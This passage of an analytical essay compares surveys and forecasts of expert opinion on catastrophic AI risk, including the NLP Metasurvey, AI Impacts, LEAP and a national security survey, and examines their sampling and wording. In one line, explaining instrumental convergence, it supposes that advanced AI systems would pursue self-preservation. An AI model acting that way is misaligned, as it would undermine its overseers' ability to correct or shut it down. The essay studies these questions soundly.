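The respondents' views may well match those of AI experts in general. The catastrophe statement was one of 32, and Michael advertised the survey as a study of opinion in the field, not of AI risk, so researchers who worried about catastrophe had no special reason to take part. But about three quarters of respondents followed NLP on Twitter, and people who see a lot of online argument about AI may be more worried than their colleagues, or more tired of the subject.

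### Whether to reweight the answers

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving extra weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Michael and colleagues decided against this for three reasons. They had no reliable figures on the make-up of the target population, only stand-ins such as ACL membership, which could add their own bias. Some groups were so small that extra weight would mostly have amplified noise. And the few people in Asia who responded were probably not typical of researchers there, so giving them more weight might have made the result harder to interpret.

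About 26 respondents lived in Asia and the Pacific, including roughly three in India and three in Japan. To match the region's share of ACL members, each of the 26 would have to count as more than three people. Even a random sample of 26 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

Still, the unweighted figure gives more than half of the weight to researchers in the United States, who were overrepresented. Michael and colleagues could have printed a reweighted figure next to the raw one, though it would probably have been similar. For example, if half of the respondents in Asia and the Pacific agreed with the statement, and 35% of everyone else did, the unweighted total would be 36% and the reweighted total 39%. Reweighting by region can't fix the more serious problem that researchers who answer surveys may differ from those in the same region who don't.

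Michael and colleagues also argue that the survey's problems should apply equally to the prediction questions, so predicted and actual agreement can still be compared. This is convincing for vague wording, since someone who takes "plausible" to mean "likely" presumably expects colleagues to read it the same way. It is less convincing for the make-up of the sample, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole target population, most of whom never answered. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, actual agreement among respondents would rise, but predicted agreement might not.

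Michael and colleagues recognise a similar problem elsewhere in the survey. Respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues thought private firms had too much influence, possibly because they assumed more of them worked in industry. The close match between 36% and 37% on the catastrophe statement is therefore only weak evidence that the sample was representative.

### Machine learning researchers

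The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, around the same time as the Metasurvey, and again in October 2023. The first survey had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. For the second, the group contacted researchers who had published at any of six venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two surveys. The main question was what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, and different respondents saw different versions of it.

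| Version of the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

Each version had about 150 answers in 2022 and at least 655 in 2023. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

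These percentages are not comparable with the 36% because they are probabilities rather than shares of respondents. The questions also differ. Extinction or permanent disempowerment is worse than the catastrophe statement required, and two of the three versions have no time limit. In 2023, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The similarity to the 36% is misleading, because Grace and colleagues had told them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the equivalent figure for 2022 was 48%.

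In the two surveys from 2022, most of the machine learning researchers gave human extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5%, yet most of the NLP researchers denied that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was even plausible. The NLP researchers may have been more sceptical, or many of them may not call a 5% chance plausible. The format probably matters too, since a person who has to enter a percentage may write 5% for something they consider very unlikely. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of improbable events.

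AI Impacts did more than the Metasurvey's team to limit response bias. It sent individual invitations that mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. According to its *FAQ* on methods, 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% for extinction, so the result doesn't depend on those who had thought about the subject a lot. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities. If NLP researchers in Asia are similar, their absence from the Metasurvey made the 36% too low.

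Some researchers objected to the AI Impacts questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. The Metasurvey's catastrophe statement is open to the same complaint.

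OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents' forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their answers about extinction hardly changed. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and promised the results soon, but does not seem to have published them. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 but reports only the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

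### Agreement depends on the statement

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a format closer to the Metasurvey's. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (10%) responded. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a neutral option.

Of these respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to pay attention to it. But a journalist could have used the same 111 people's answers to support a headline about widespread concern or one about widespread doubt.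 Neither percentage is directly comparable to the 36%, since Field did not ask whether a catastrophe was plausible, specify how bad it would be or set a deadline.

Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with the basic ideas.

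Field's survey doesn't show that learning the ideas makes people worried, though it may. People who already find the danger believable have more reason to read about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, through a fellowship in AI safety, so it isn't surprising that they were familiar with the ideas and concerned. It is unclear from this finding whether the 64% who disagreed in the Metasurvey had rejected the arguments for catastrophic risk or had never come across them.

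### Forecasts of a defined catastrophe

The closest match to the catastrophe statement comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), because its forecasters gave probabilities up to 2100 for a specific death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which makes regular forecasts about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

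Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that a catastrophe related to AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. At the current world population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters answered separately for a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

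| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thus consider such a catastrophe unlikely this century in either scenario, but five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 15%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

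Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that rapid progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The estimates fall from 62% for this event to between 1% and 5% for the larger one by the same date, so they depend heavily on how severe the outcome is. This supports the Metasurvey respondents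 who complained that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison.

We can't tell from these forecasts what share of the panel would have agreed with the catastrophe statement, since that depends on what each expert takes "plausible" to mean. The forecasts also depend on how fast AI advances, while the Metasurvey's respondents had to make their own assumptions about that. The five-year window excludes a catastrophe that unfolds over decades, and the panel's experts are not a sample of NLP researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no sample size or response rate, so it is hard to judge how well the medians represent experts in general.

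### People who work on national security

Many of the catastrophes that NLP researchers might have pictured depend on armies, governments and weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, says in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that they included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

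The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey in which 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. The figure is close to the Metasurvey's 36%, but the death toll is far lower than an all-out nuclear war might cause, the deadline is earlier, and respondents had to accept a specific probability to count towards the 40%.

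The survey is more useful for judging a scenario some NLP researchers had imagined, in which an AI system contributes to a false alarm during an international crisis. Asked about the use of AI in nuclear command, 62% of the practitioners who answered chose erroneous or ambiguous warnings as a top risk, and the same share chose people's tendency to trust automated systems under time pressure. In their written answers, most feared accidental nuclear use or escalation more than a deliberate attack. So people with relevant experience take the scenario seriously, although they did not estimate how often such errors would lead to war.

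The institute's summary includes no response rate. Its partner and supporter was the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Practitioners who already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, though the partnership doesn't invalidate the answers.

Definitions of catastrophe vary even more widely elsewhere. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count if the losses were large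 enough.

None of these surveys sampled NLP researchers as a group, so they don't show whether that group's views on the risk have changed since 2022.

### Whether expert opinion is evidence of risk

Even if exactly 36% of all NLP researchers agreed with the catastrophe statement, that would not show that the danger is real. Michael and colleagues doubt that combining NLP researchers' opinions produces a reliable forecast. Grace and colleagues similarly caution that their own respondents are experts in AI but not in forecasting, and that their answers differ so much that few can be close to the truth. Dietterich does not think most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis", and would prefer research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. His criticism applies strongly to the Metasurvey, because its respondents answered quickly and did not have to give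 reasons.

AI Impacts offers two reasons to listen to researchers anyway. First, surveys disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The Metasurvey supports a similar point about catastrophe, which response bias can't undermine, because at least about 94 active NLP researchers thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, however the other 95% of the field would have answered. Second, governments have to act on guesses about the future, and well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated ones of whoever is in charge. That justifies consulting researchers, but not treating the share who agree as a measure of the danger.

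The prediction questions allow a further test, using a method Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed for finding the right answer when only a well-informed minority knows it. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that is more common than the group predicted, even if most people give the other one.

Suppose a pollster asks a crowd whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty percent say yes, and the 40% who know that it is Canberra say no. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect many others to get it wrong. The crowd's average prediction might therefore be 75% yes and 25% no. The rule selects "no", the correct answer, because its 40% share is higher than the predicted 25%.

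The catastrophe statement had 36% agreement, compared with a predicted 37%. That difference is much smaller than the margin of error, so the rule favours neither side. The rule does favour the statement that automation could plausibly transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which had 73% agreement, compared with a predicted 57%.

Michael and colleagues do not treat surprisingly popular answers as true, and they note that the method has had more mixed results with predictions than with facts. Unsure respondents may also have guessed close to 50%, which would make majority views look surprisingly popular, right or wrong. The method also depends on somebody knowing the answer. Some people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it isn't clear that any NLP researcher could similarly know whether AI could cause a catastrophe this century.
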